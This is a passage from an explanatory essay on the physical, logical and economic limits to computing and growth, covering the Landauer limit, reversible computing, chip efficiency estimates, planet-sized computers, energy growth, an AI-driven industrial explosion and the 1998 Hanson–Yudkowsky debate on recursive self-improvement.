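Chemistry also limits speed, because above about 10^15 changes a second, each change involves more energy than the bonds between atoms can withstand, and the machine starts to break up. Drexler's mechanical computers would be about a million times slower than that limit, because they work by moving rods, and a push can't travel along a rod faster than sound.

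Sandberg also thought that the matter in dead stars might store up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre in a white dwarf and up to 10^40 in a neutron star. The second figure assumes that stable structures can exist at such densities, and he said nobody knew whether they can.

Heat limits a solid computer much more tightly than storage or speed does, so a computer that is both dense and fast has to erase almost nothing. Suppose a cubic centimetre of material held only 10^12 bits, one five-billionth of Sandberg's density, and each bit changed 10^15 times a second, erasing its old value every time. At room temperature, the material would give off at least 2.8 million watts and vaporise. If Lloyd's solid kilogram erased a bit at every operation, it would produce about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

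### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so someone who sees a 0 cannot tell which of the three other pairs of inputs produced it. NOT loses no information, because you can always work out its input from its output.

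In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that lose no information. The Toffoli gate is one such operation. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Because the first two are unchanged, applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

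A reversible computer still accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as before. Bennett's solution was to compute the answer, copy it, and run the calculation backwards until the working memory is blank again. According to Sandberg, this takes a fixed multiple of the original time and slightly more memory. Each step draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns most of it afterwards.

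Correcting errors still takes energy. An error-correcting circuit turns many possible wrong states into the one right state. That loses information, so the Landauer limit applies, but the minimum energy now depends on the number of errors instead of the number of operations. If Lloyd's solid kilogram made one error in every 10^15 operations, correcting them all at room temperature would take at least 29 kilowatts, instead of 3 × 10^19 watts. Removing that much heat from a one-kilogram object would be hard, but it is conceivable.

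Designers can make errors rarer by putting a higher energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance that random heat pushes a bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of 10^-19 joules, typical of a chemical bond, this factor is about 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. Cooling the machine to 150 K squares the factor, reducing it to about 10^-21. In a reversible computer, a high barrier does not by itself waste energy, because the machine gets the energy back. But some errors, such as those from cosmic rays and faulty programs, do not depend on temperature.

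Sandberg mentions another energy requirement. A computer that takes in information from the outside world cannot count on being able to reverse that step later, because the world will have changed. Only a machine that took in no outside information could avoid this requirement.

Quantum computers are also subject to the Landauer limit, although their basic steps are reversible. *Bits per joule* argues that preparing the quantum bits, measuring them and correcting their errors dissipate energy on the scale of that limit.

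Reversible computing reduces the energy a computation uses but does not eliminate it. Lloyd reports that engineers had already built reversible electronic circuits that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. But these circuits save the most energy when they run slowly, so designers have to trade speed against heat.

### Limits that come from logic

All these limits concern how many operations a machine can perform, not how many a problem requires. In his 1998 comment for Hanson's symposium, Nielsen pointed out that mathematics restricts even a dominant AI, and that people can discover these restrictions without knowing what technology the AI will use.

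The ban on copying unknown quantum states, which he also used against the claim that nobody can foresee anything after a singularity, is part logic and part physics. If a machine could copy either of two quantum states that are different but not perfectly distinguishable, someone could make many copies of an unknown one, measure them all, and tell almost perfectly which state it was. Quantum mechanics does not allow this, so no such machine can exist.

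His purely logical example was the Succinct Circuit Value problem. In the ordinary Circuit Value problem, the task is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates, which a computer can do easily by working through the gates one at a time. In the succinct version, the computer receives only a short description from which it can work out any part of the circuit. A description a few pages long can specify a circuit with 2^300 gates, or about 2 × 10^90. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would take about 10^32 years to go through them one by one.

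Computer scientists have proved that no method avoids this in general on an ordinary computer, where the time for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the description. Nielsen overstated this result by writing that they had also proved it for quantum computers. Quantum computers can imitate ordinary computers that make random choices, and in 1998 nobody had ruled out a shortcut even for those, although most researchers expected that none existed.

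The argument shows that a superintelligence could not do everything, but it does little to limit how far one could surpass people. Humans cannot solve the hardest cases of Succinct Circuit Value either, yet they have built a technological civilisation. Many useful problems are easier than their worst cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

### Whether known physics is final

All of the physical limits assume that present theories are correct. Yudkowsky thought this a poor assumption. In June 1999 he read a news report that he thought removed the limits black holes set on planet-sized computers. In *Fractal Tardis Brains*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that even human intelligence raises the apparent limits of physics by a few orders of magnitude every couple of years, and he doubted that superintelligences would ever reach a final limit.

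He was right that apparent limits can turn out to be wrong. Von Neumann's guess about the heat of computation was one such limit, and closer analysis by Landauer and Bennett showed that it was mistaken. Physicists also lack a tested theory of quantum gravity, so any figure for a computer near the density of a black hole is provisional.

But research has lowered limits as well as raised them. Margolus and Levitin found a limit on speed where earlier theorems had set none. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, a later reply to Lloyd, argues that because of gravity, his maximum speed is too high by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial. Yudkowsky counted only the revisions that raised the limits. Even if every revision had raised them, there could still be a true ceiling that no one had found.

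Some limits are also better established than others. A theory of quantum gravity might well change how much information a black hole can hold, but the Landauer limit rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which still held after relativity and quantum mechanics. Computer designers would be unwise to count on that law failing. The argument for a singularity does not need new physics if the known limits are far above what people and machines do today.

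### The room above current chips

The AI chips of 2026 use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors would perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second when training AI models with 4-bit numbers. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, or about 7 × 10^-14 joules per operation, which is 25 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. NVIDIA gives a higher figure for running finished models, 2 × 10^21 operations a second, but the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood assumes that it relies on sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero.

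A fair comparison has to count all the bits an arithmetic operation loses, which is more than one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, does this for operations on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two numbers into one, so it loses eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to cover the intermediate steps. The ceiling is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought put the hardware of early 2025 at about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a factor of three million. NVIDIA's figures for Rubin at 8 bits give 7 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the newer chips have hardly narrowed the gap.

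Assuming ten erasures is optimistic, because a conventional circuit loses information at nearly every gate inside the multiplier. Only an unusual design could get close to this ceiling.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated a much lower ceiling for chips of the present kind. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They considered two main costs:

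- Switching transistors. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, and a 4-bit operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 of them.
- Charging wires. The energy depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Engineers can shorten the wires and lower the voltage, but the capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed in 15 years.

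"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates the ceiling on efficiency for conventional chips by drawing many random combinations of values from the plausible ranges for its inputs. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. That is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the leading chip of 2023. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the ceiling in about two decades.

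Wires matter because moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip, and about 5,000 for fetching a bit from external memory. Physicists are still working out how little energy moving data could take. In *Heat limits on communication in computers*, Oxford (2026) reports on work by Abhishek Yadav and David Wolpert and says that this part of a computer's energy budget has remained poorly understood.

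Three years after that estimate, most of the possible improvement in efficiency remains. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for 16-bit numbers at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 achieved 1.4 × 10^12, and NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin data centre give 1.6 × 10^12. The comparison somewhat understates Rubin's gain, because the H100 figure covers only the chip and the Rubin figure covers a whole site. Even so, it suggests that much of the recent progress has come from using numbers with fewer bits. Little more improvement can come from this, because some numbers are already down to 4 bits and the minimum is one.

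Other estimates from 2026 differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* says that a modern logic gate typically uses 10^5 times the Landauer minimum. *Photons = Tokens* counts only the information in a finished token (a word or part of a word). At 12 bits per token, the Landauer minimum is 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, and the paper finds that current systems use about 10^19 times more.

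| What the estimate compares | Possible improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The H100 with the best possible CMOS chip | About 200 times | Ho and colleagues |
| One logic gate with one erasure | About 10^5 times | *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* |
| One 8-bit operation with ten erasures | About 3 × 10^6 times | Forethought |
| One token with the erasure of its 12 bits | About 10^19 times | *Photons = Tokens* |

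The last figure is so large because a language model performs billions or trillions of operations to produce one token, and the estimate treats all of them as avoidable. A perfect reversible computer could in principle undo that work and erase only the result. The 10^19 figure is irrelevant to conventional computers. The first figure is the most useful for the next decade or two, and the third shows what a different technology might achieve without reversible computing. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on the Landauer scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", which fairly describes the last two figures.

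Better software would let a machine do more with each operation. Forethought estimates that it could add another 12 orders of magnitude, but this is much more speculative than the hardware figures. The estimate starts from a guess about how much computing a future model would need compared with a human learner, then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better methods than the brain's.

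Human brains also seem to be well below the ceiling. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second over thirty years. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would perform about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, a few times more than Rubin. Forethought's ceiling for conventional computing is about half a million times higher than that. Nobody knows the brain's efficiency to within several orders of magnitude, but even if it is a thousand times higher than this estimate, the ceiling would still be hundreds of times higher.

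## How large a mind can be and how long growth can last

A builder who cannot make processors any faster can still add more of them. In the early 1990s the extropians took this idea to an extreme with the Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. Physics allows single components far better than those in today's chips, but a very large machine's abilities also depend on how long signals take to cross it and how it gets rid of its heat. Heat, the speed of light and the supply of energy also limit how long an economy can keep growing.

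### Speed against size

Gravity limits the size of a solid machine, because the weight of the outer layers presses on the centre. Sandberg estimates that diamond collapses at about 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, the pressure at which pushing two neighbouring atoms together takes as much work as the energy of the bond between them. A solid diamond sphere reaches this pressure at its centre when its radius is about 9,760 km, one and a half times the Earth's. A looser structure with half the density could have up to twice the radius and four times the mass.

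Light needs about 0.065 seconds to cross the diamond sphere. A person would hardly notice the delay, but a processor that takes one step every nanosecond would take 65 million steps while a message travelled from the far side. If the processor had to request the message first, the round trip would last 130 million steps.

Sandberg measures this problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

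In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres a second, which takes about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's cycle takes about as long, so S is about 1, and the parts of the brain can exchange signals about once per cycle. For the diamond sphere with nanosecond steps, S is 65 million.

To keep S near 1, designers have to make faster machines smaller. With nanosecond steps, the parts must lie within about 30 centimetres of one another, and with steps a million times shorter, within 0.3 micrometres. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post, calculates speed from size instead, and finds that a computer with a radius of 6,000 km could take only 25 steps a second if all its parts had to stay synchronized.

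In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Hans Moravec (1992) explained that as thought speeds up, more subjective time passes while a message travels between two fixed places, so the places seem to move apart. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a light signal from London to New York would take about five hours of subjective time, and one from the Earth to the Moon about two weeks.

The speed of light limits the size of a single mind. A person takes at least a tenth of a second to react, and light travels 30,000 km in that time. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over that distance before signal delays slowed it down. At a million times human speed, it would have to fit within 30 metres to avoid being slowed.

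Denser matter would shorten the delays. In May 1999, the programmer Billy Brown compared two designs in *Jupiter brain substrate* (Brown 1999), a message to the Extropians list. He estimated that a 100,000 km wide sphere of nanocomputers could carry out about 10^49 instructions a second, and that signals would take up to ten seconds to spread through it. He also estimated that a shell ten metres thick on a neutron star 10 km across could carry out a hundred times as many, with a delay of under a millisecond. But nobody knows whether stable structures can exist at such densities. The sphere was also about five times wider than Sandberg's limit for solid diamond.

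### Why heat and wiring dominate

Brown had no estimate of the heat, but he guessed correctly that it would be multiples of the Sun's output. If each instruction in his nanocomputer sphere erased one bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit would require about 3 × 10^28 watts, or about 70 times the Sun's output.

A large machine has trouble with heat because its volume grows with the cube of its radius, while the surface that radiates the heat grows only with the square. For a sphere that gives off P watts per cubic metre and can stand a temperature T, Sandberg finds a maximum radius of:

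r = 3σT⁴ / P

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. A human brain gives off about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball of machinery that gave off heat at that rate and could withstand 1,000 K could have a radius of at most 12 metres. The diamond sphere could give off no more than about a sixtieth of a watt per cubic metre, 800,000 times less than a brain.

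Pipes and large radiators would help cool a large computer, but the pipes take up room. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a machine one kilometre in radius, cooled by a circulating fluid and built from quantum-dot circuits, which use single electrons as switches. If the machine ran at full speed, the pipes would leave less than 1 per cent of its volume for computing.

Running the circuits at 3 per cent of full speed would cut their heat a thousandfold. Computing elements could then fill 86 per cent of the volume, and the slower machine would do several times more work in total. A designer who wants the most computing from a large machine should therefore run it slowly, unless answers are needed quickly.

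Sandberg worked out one such design, called Zeus, in an appendix. It is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Fusion reactors outside the sphere power it, and a surrounding shield blocks radiation and carries the radiators. Zeus's basic unit is a node 0.3 millimetres across, which light can cross in a trillionth of a second, the same time the node takes for one step.

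Each node has 100 links, nearly all of them to neighbours, but one in a hundred crosses the sphere. These long links are only a tenth of a micrometre wide, but they are thousands of kilometres long and together take up 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. Zeus would therefore be a ball of optical cable covered by a layer of computing machinery 1,350 metres thick, rather like the thin cortex around the white matter of a brain.

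Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 nodes, but a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10^28. At a trillion steps a second each, that many nodes would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations a second, not the 10^49 he states. He treats each node as a single processor, though a node could hold many. The corrected total still equals 5 × 10^25 human brains, by Forethought's rough estimate of how many operations a brain performs.

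Zeus could do this only if it erased almost nothing. Sandberg keeps it at 4 K, where it can radiate ten billion watts into space. This is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second, or one bit for every 200 million operations. Sending messages would also produce heat, and might well produce most of it. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to be almost entirely reversible, or else mainly store information and do little processing.

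### Shells around a star

A machine that erases more information needs more surface to radiate the heat. Robert Bradbury argued on the Extropians list in July 1999 that this made Jupiter brains obsolete, because something the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting. A body with Jupiter's surface area would have to be at about 18,000 K to radiate the Sun's full output. Pumping coolant through so large a solid would also waste most of its energy on friction.

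Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, proposed a set of nested shells around a star, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The idea extends Freeman Dyson's suggestion that a civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Bradbury's innermost shell would absorb the star's light and compute with it. Its waste heat would power a cooler, slower shell outside it, and so on. Messages would mostly travel inwards, where the distances are shorter.

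Bradbury also considered layers of many small Jupiter brains, but each would heat its neighbours on every side. His shells have the same problem to some extent, because a warm shell radiates inwards as well as outwards unless its inner face reflects the heat. He admitted that no single design is best for everything. A compact machine might solve some problems sooner, while the shells would suit the largest problems and minds.

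Sandberg's own version, Uranos, is a single swarm of collectors and computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun. He estimates that it could erase 8 × 10^45 bits a second, about thirty trillion times as many as Zeus. But a message between two of its parts would take 11 minutes on average.

A larger, colder shell could erase more bits with the same sunlight, since each erasure takes less energy at a lower temperature. Past a certain size, though, the shell is so close to the temperature of space that it can extract little useful work. Sandberg puts the best distance from the Sun at 629 light-hours, about 150 times as far out as Neptune. He dismisses a shell of that size as impractical because it would need too much material and signals would take too long.

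### One mind or a society

These figures mean that a very fast mind has to be small, while a very large one either thinks slowly as a whole or consists of parts that think independently and exchange results when they can. Uranos would take nearly 10^15 steps while an average message was in transit, so its parts would have plenty of time to reach different conclusions.

Sandberg doubted that this rules out large unified minds. In human brains, fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower ones step in to regulate them. People still experience themselves as a single mind acting in real time, and often take credit for actions that began before they were conscious of them. He conjectured that a mind with many more levels could be far larger and still experience itself as one.

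This is plausible for a mind whose parts share the same aims, but the delay would make it harder to keep those aims shared. The fast parts could rewrite themselves many times before the slow levels noticed. Whether the result was one mind or a society would depend on how well its designers had kept the parts loyal, a problem people already face with companies and empires.

The limits on size count against the idea of a single mind that grows to the size of a solar system while still thinking as fast as its smallest parts. They don't make a superintelligence less likely, because a machine 30 metres wide could think far faster than any human, and people would have no reason to build a Jupiter brain first.

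### Why growth levels off

Growth inside any fixed limit tends to follow an S-curve. In the standard equation, a quantity x grows at the rate:

r × x × (1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when x is far below it. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows down. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the theorist Theodore Modis uses this pattern to argue against Kurzweil. He holds that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, so runaway growth is impossible.

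The pattern is common, but it is little help in predicting when growth will slow. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than exponential, a difference nobody could detect in real economic data. People who extend a trend also tend to choose the quantity that has grown most impressively, which may be the one about to level off. In 1960 a forecaster might have extended the rising speed of passenger aircraft, but airliners today cruise no faster than the first Boeing 707s.

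Modis estimates that growth from the "knee" in Kurzweil's curves could continue by only about a factor of ten. He defines the knee as the point where an S-curve begins to fall below the matching exponential. This happens at roughly a tenth of the ceiling, so the factor of ten follows from the definition. The estimate applies only if growth has already begun to fall behind the exponential. Modis cites American national product and some other trends as evidence that it has, but a slowdown in one country's output does not establish a ceiling for computing.

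Kurzweil replied to such arguments in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but expected a new one to take over when the old one levelled off, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He thought the final limits on computing were real but too distant to prevent a singularity. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* starts from the same physics, including Lloyd's calculations, and concludes that present exponential growth must end "relatively soon". The two positions are compatible. By Forethought's estimate, conventional computers could become about three million times more efficient, which is 21 or 22 doublings. Growth at the present rate would use these up soon compared with the age of civilisation, but they are more than enough to transform the world.

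After efficiency reaches its ceiling, computing can grow only with the supply of matter and energy. Nick Szabo, who had written for *Extropy*, pointed out that this supply grows at most with the cube of time. Nothing can travel faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have spread through a sphere at most t light-years in radius. Even if resources filled space evenly, growth would be 3/t a year, or 3 per cent in the hundredth year and 0.3 per cent in the thousandth. Space is mostly empty, and the nearest star is more than four light-years away, so real growth would usually be slower.

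### How long the energy would last

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting all sources. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it increases tenfold every century, and the time needed to close the gap is:

ln 6,000 / ln 1.023 ≈ 380 years

At 30 per cent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it would take 33 years. The table gives the time to reach three limits. Its last column is for energy use that doubles every year.

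| Limit | Multiple of present use | At 2.3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 60 | 180 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 380 years | 33 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,350 years | 117 years | 44 years |

Fusion would not remove the second limit, because nearly all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat. If fusion plants released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now, and its surface would warm by more than 50 °C. Even waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would warm it by about 0.7 °C, not counting feedbacks or greenhouse warming. Solar panels largely avoid this problem because they use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but their output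 is limited by the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The table has a third row because industry could move into space. Beyond that, the speed of light limits growth. If a civilisation already used the Sun's whole output and its energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would need the output of a hundred billion stars after about 1,100 years. The galaxy has roughly that many stars, but even ships travelling at the speed of light would have reached only a small part of it by then.

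### Ten thousand years at the present rate

An economist can object that wealth is not energy, since people might keep producing more value from the same number of watts, as they have with computers. An argument about atoms answers part of this objection. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

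Hanson had made a similar argument with a faster growth rate, a doubling every 15 years, which would multiply the economy by about 10^200 in ten thousand years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support some 10^130 of today's world economies. Karnofsky's rate gives a factor of only about 10^86 over the same period. The two results differ by about 114 orders of magnitude, but the conclusion is the same. The economy runs out of atoms after about eight thousand years at Karnofsky's rate and after about three and a half thousand at Hanson's.

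Neither calculation is a strict proof, because value depends on what people want, and one arrangement of atoms might be worth far more than another arrangement of the same atoms. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to believe that a single atom's share of the future could be worth more than everything people produce today. That is hard to believe of any arrangement of matter, and the number of possible arrangements is finite.

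The argument implies that growth cannot continue at its present rate forever, but not how it will end. Growth might fade over the next few centuries, stop in a catastrophe, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. A singularity would fit the last case. Growth would be very fast for a short period, and then the economy could expand only as fast as ships could reach new stars.

### How fast factories could multiply

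Growth at 30 per cent a year or more would require the economy to make workers as quickly as it makes machines, which it cannot do today. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, described how AI might make this possible. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. Eventually, nanotechnology might allow machines to copy themselves in days or weeks. If energy use doubled every week, after about three months it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

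Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since tested the middle stage against the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

The method resembles a calculation about seed corn. If each bushel sown yields three and nobody eats any, the harvest triples every season. In a modern economy, steel needs electricity, electricity needs turbines, and turbines need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such interdependent industries can all grow together. Binder replaces workers with robots and chips in this calculation and finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years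 with construction delays included.

The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, but if robots could staff them, it would make sense to reinvest far more. Binder calculates that the economy would then double every 20 months, even if half of all output went to consumption. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

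He also considers what might run short:

- Electricity generation would grow slowly at first, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.
- Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would double in closer to two years than one.
- Other minerals should last much longer. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.
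- Some tasks might still need people. If one task in twenty did, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

*AI industrial takeoff part 1*, which uses the same kind of calculation, reports that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's result depends on full automation, so it is compatible with a forecast that AI will fall short of that, but it counts against the view that growth would remain slow even after machines could do all the work.

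The tables are less informative about the start of the process, because they record how established industries supply one another and the robot industry is tiny. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output of humanoids had been doubling every six months, while the average doubling time across all types of robot was about three years. Most parts are easy to obtain, except for high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. The present supply of reducers would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, and production would reach that limit in two and a half years at the recent pace. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but it would have to rise a long way to meet Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years.

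Energy also limits growth, however well an economy is organised. A solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as it takes to make another panel. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* explains that this time limits how fast any economy that runs on such panels can grow, even if everything else is free. If it were six months, the economy could not double in less than about four months. Doubling in days would require panels that take far less energy to make, or a different source of power.

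### The grid in 2026

AI data centres already show how physical supply constrains a growing industry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) followed 93 purpose-built AI sites whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Their capacity doubled about every seven months, faster than Binder's automated economy. Zeus would use less power than these sites, since it would give off ten gigawatts of waste heat.

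The whole industry grows much more slowly. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. The agency's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to 1,000, which implies growth of 15 to 16 per cent a year. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing about 114 gigawatts continuously, or a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the planet's energy budget will not limit AI this decade.

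Local power grids already limit the growth of data centres. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now supply at their peak, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. Chip packaging, memory and power equipment are also scarce, and the agency expects these shortages to slow the industry's growth for years. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as a large data centre, but transmission projects can take three to five times longer.

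Grids can also connect more projects without new lines. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled waiting for a grid connection, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. The agency estimates that better equipment on existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. Much of the present limit therefore comes from how people run and regulate the grid, which an automated factory could not change by producing more cable.

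## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A factory needs gears, panels and a power line before it can build another factory, but a program that improves programs can start at once on chips that already exist. How fast the program would improve depends on whether improvements get harder to find as fast as the designer gets better, a question Good left open in 1965.

### Four years to infinity

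Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* contains the simplest argument for an explosion. Computer speeds double every two years while humans do the research. Suppose that computers as capable as humans take over. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The times add up to:

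2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing power would be infinite.

A more general version lets the feedback be stronger or weaker. If A is the speed of the computers, then:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

Here k sets the starting pace, and e measures how strongly better computers speed up their own improvement. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so Yudkowsky's halving times correspond to e = 1. The solution in that case is:

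A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

A₀ is the starting speed. The speed has doubled when kA₀t reaches one half. If that takes two years, kA₀ is one quarter per year, and the denominator reaches zero after four years.

The table shows other values of e. The first doubling always takes two years.

| e | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to grow a thousandfold | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long | 4 years | 4 years |
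| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 15 years | 30 years |
| 0 | The same | 20 years | Never |
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 150 years | Never |
| −1 | Twice as long | 2,000 years | Never |

When e is 0, better machines only just make up for harder problems, and growth is exponential. When e is below 0, growth continues without limit but keeps slowing down. With any value above 0, growth reaches infinity in a finite time, so the argument depends on whether e is above 0. That is hard to tell from a short record, because three doublings take 5.6 years when e is 0.1 and 6 years when e is 0.

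### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's passage on the Extropians mailing list on 18 September 1998. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and asked whose computing power was supposed to set the doubling time.

If the relevant computing power was that of all humanity, brains included, the record was evidence against the idea. The population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. For most of history, the population had grown a great deal while no computer hardware improved at all. If only the people and machines doing hardware research counted, their number had also risen over half a century without a matching effect, though Hanson had no figures and asked the list for some. He doubted that twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

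In his comment for the symposium, he explains that extra ability might help so little because people make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so each further year of schooling adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Computer aids had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks got harder at the same time.

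Hanson also argued that if every calculation suddenly took half as long, some kinds of production would become cheaper and the economy would grow once, but it would not necessarily grow any faster afterwards. Finney had suggested on 7 September that total computing power might be the right measure, since computers would have more of it than all human brains combined within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if this were right, and computing power kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

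Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had written the passage to introduce the idea of positive feedback, and had never meant it as a technical argument. He said it was not plausible as a forecast, because nobody could justify extending the pattern forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. The passage also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. But he still held that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and the human record is no longer a guide. In *What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter to a programming magazine in which he said that he and others had "half-seriously speculated" about infinity.

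He then gave his own forecast. With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that a singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He said he believed in it because he thought he could do it, which shows how confident he was but is not evidence about e.

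Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's evidence came from a period when human brains did the research and did not get faster. But positive feedback alone does not produce an explosion. In the table's row for −0.5, better computers add more speed per year than worse ones did, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Sullivan pointed out that the feedback had already begun. Engineers use each generation of chips to design a faster one, and he doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors. Computers might next supply the ideas as well. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why." Experts still disagree about this. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe some observers who expect fully automated AI research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of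 existing software tools.

### Whether speed is enough

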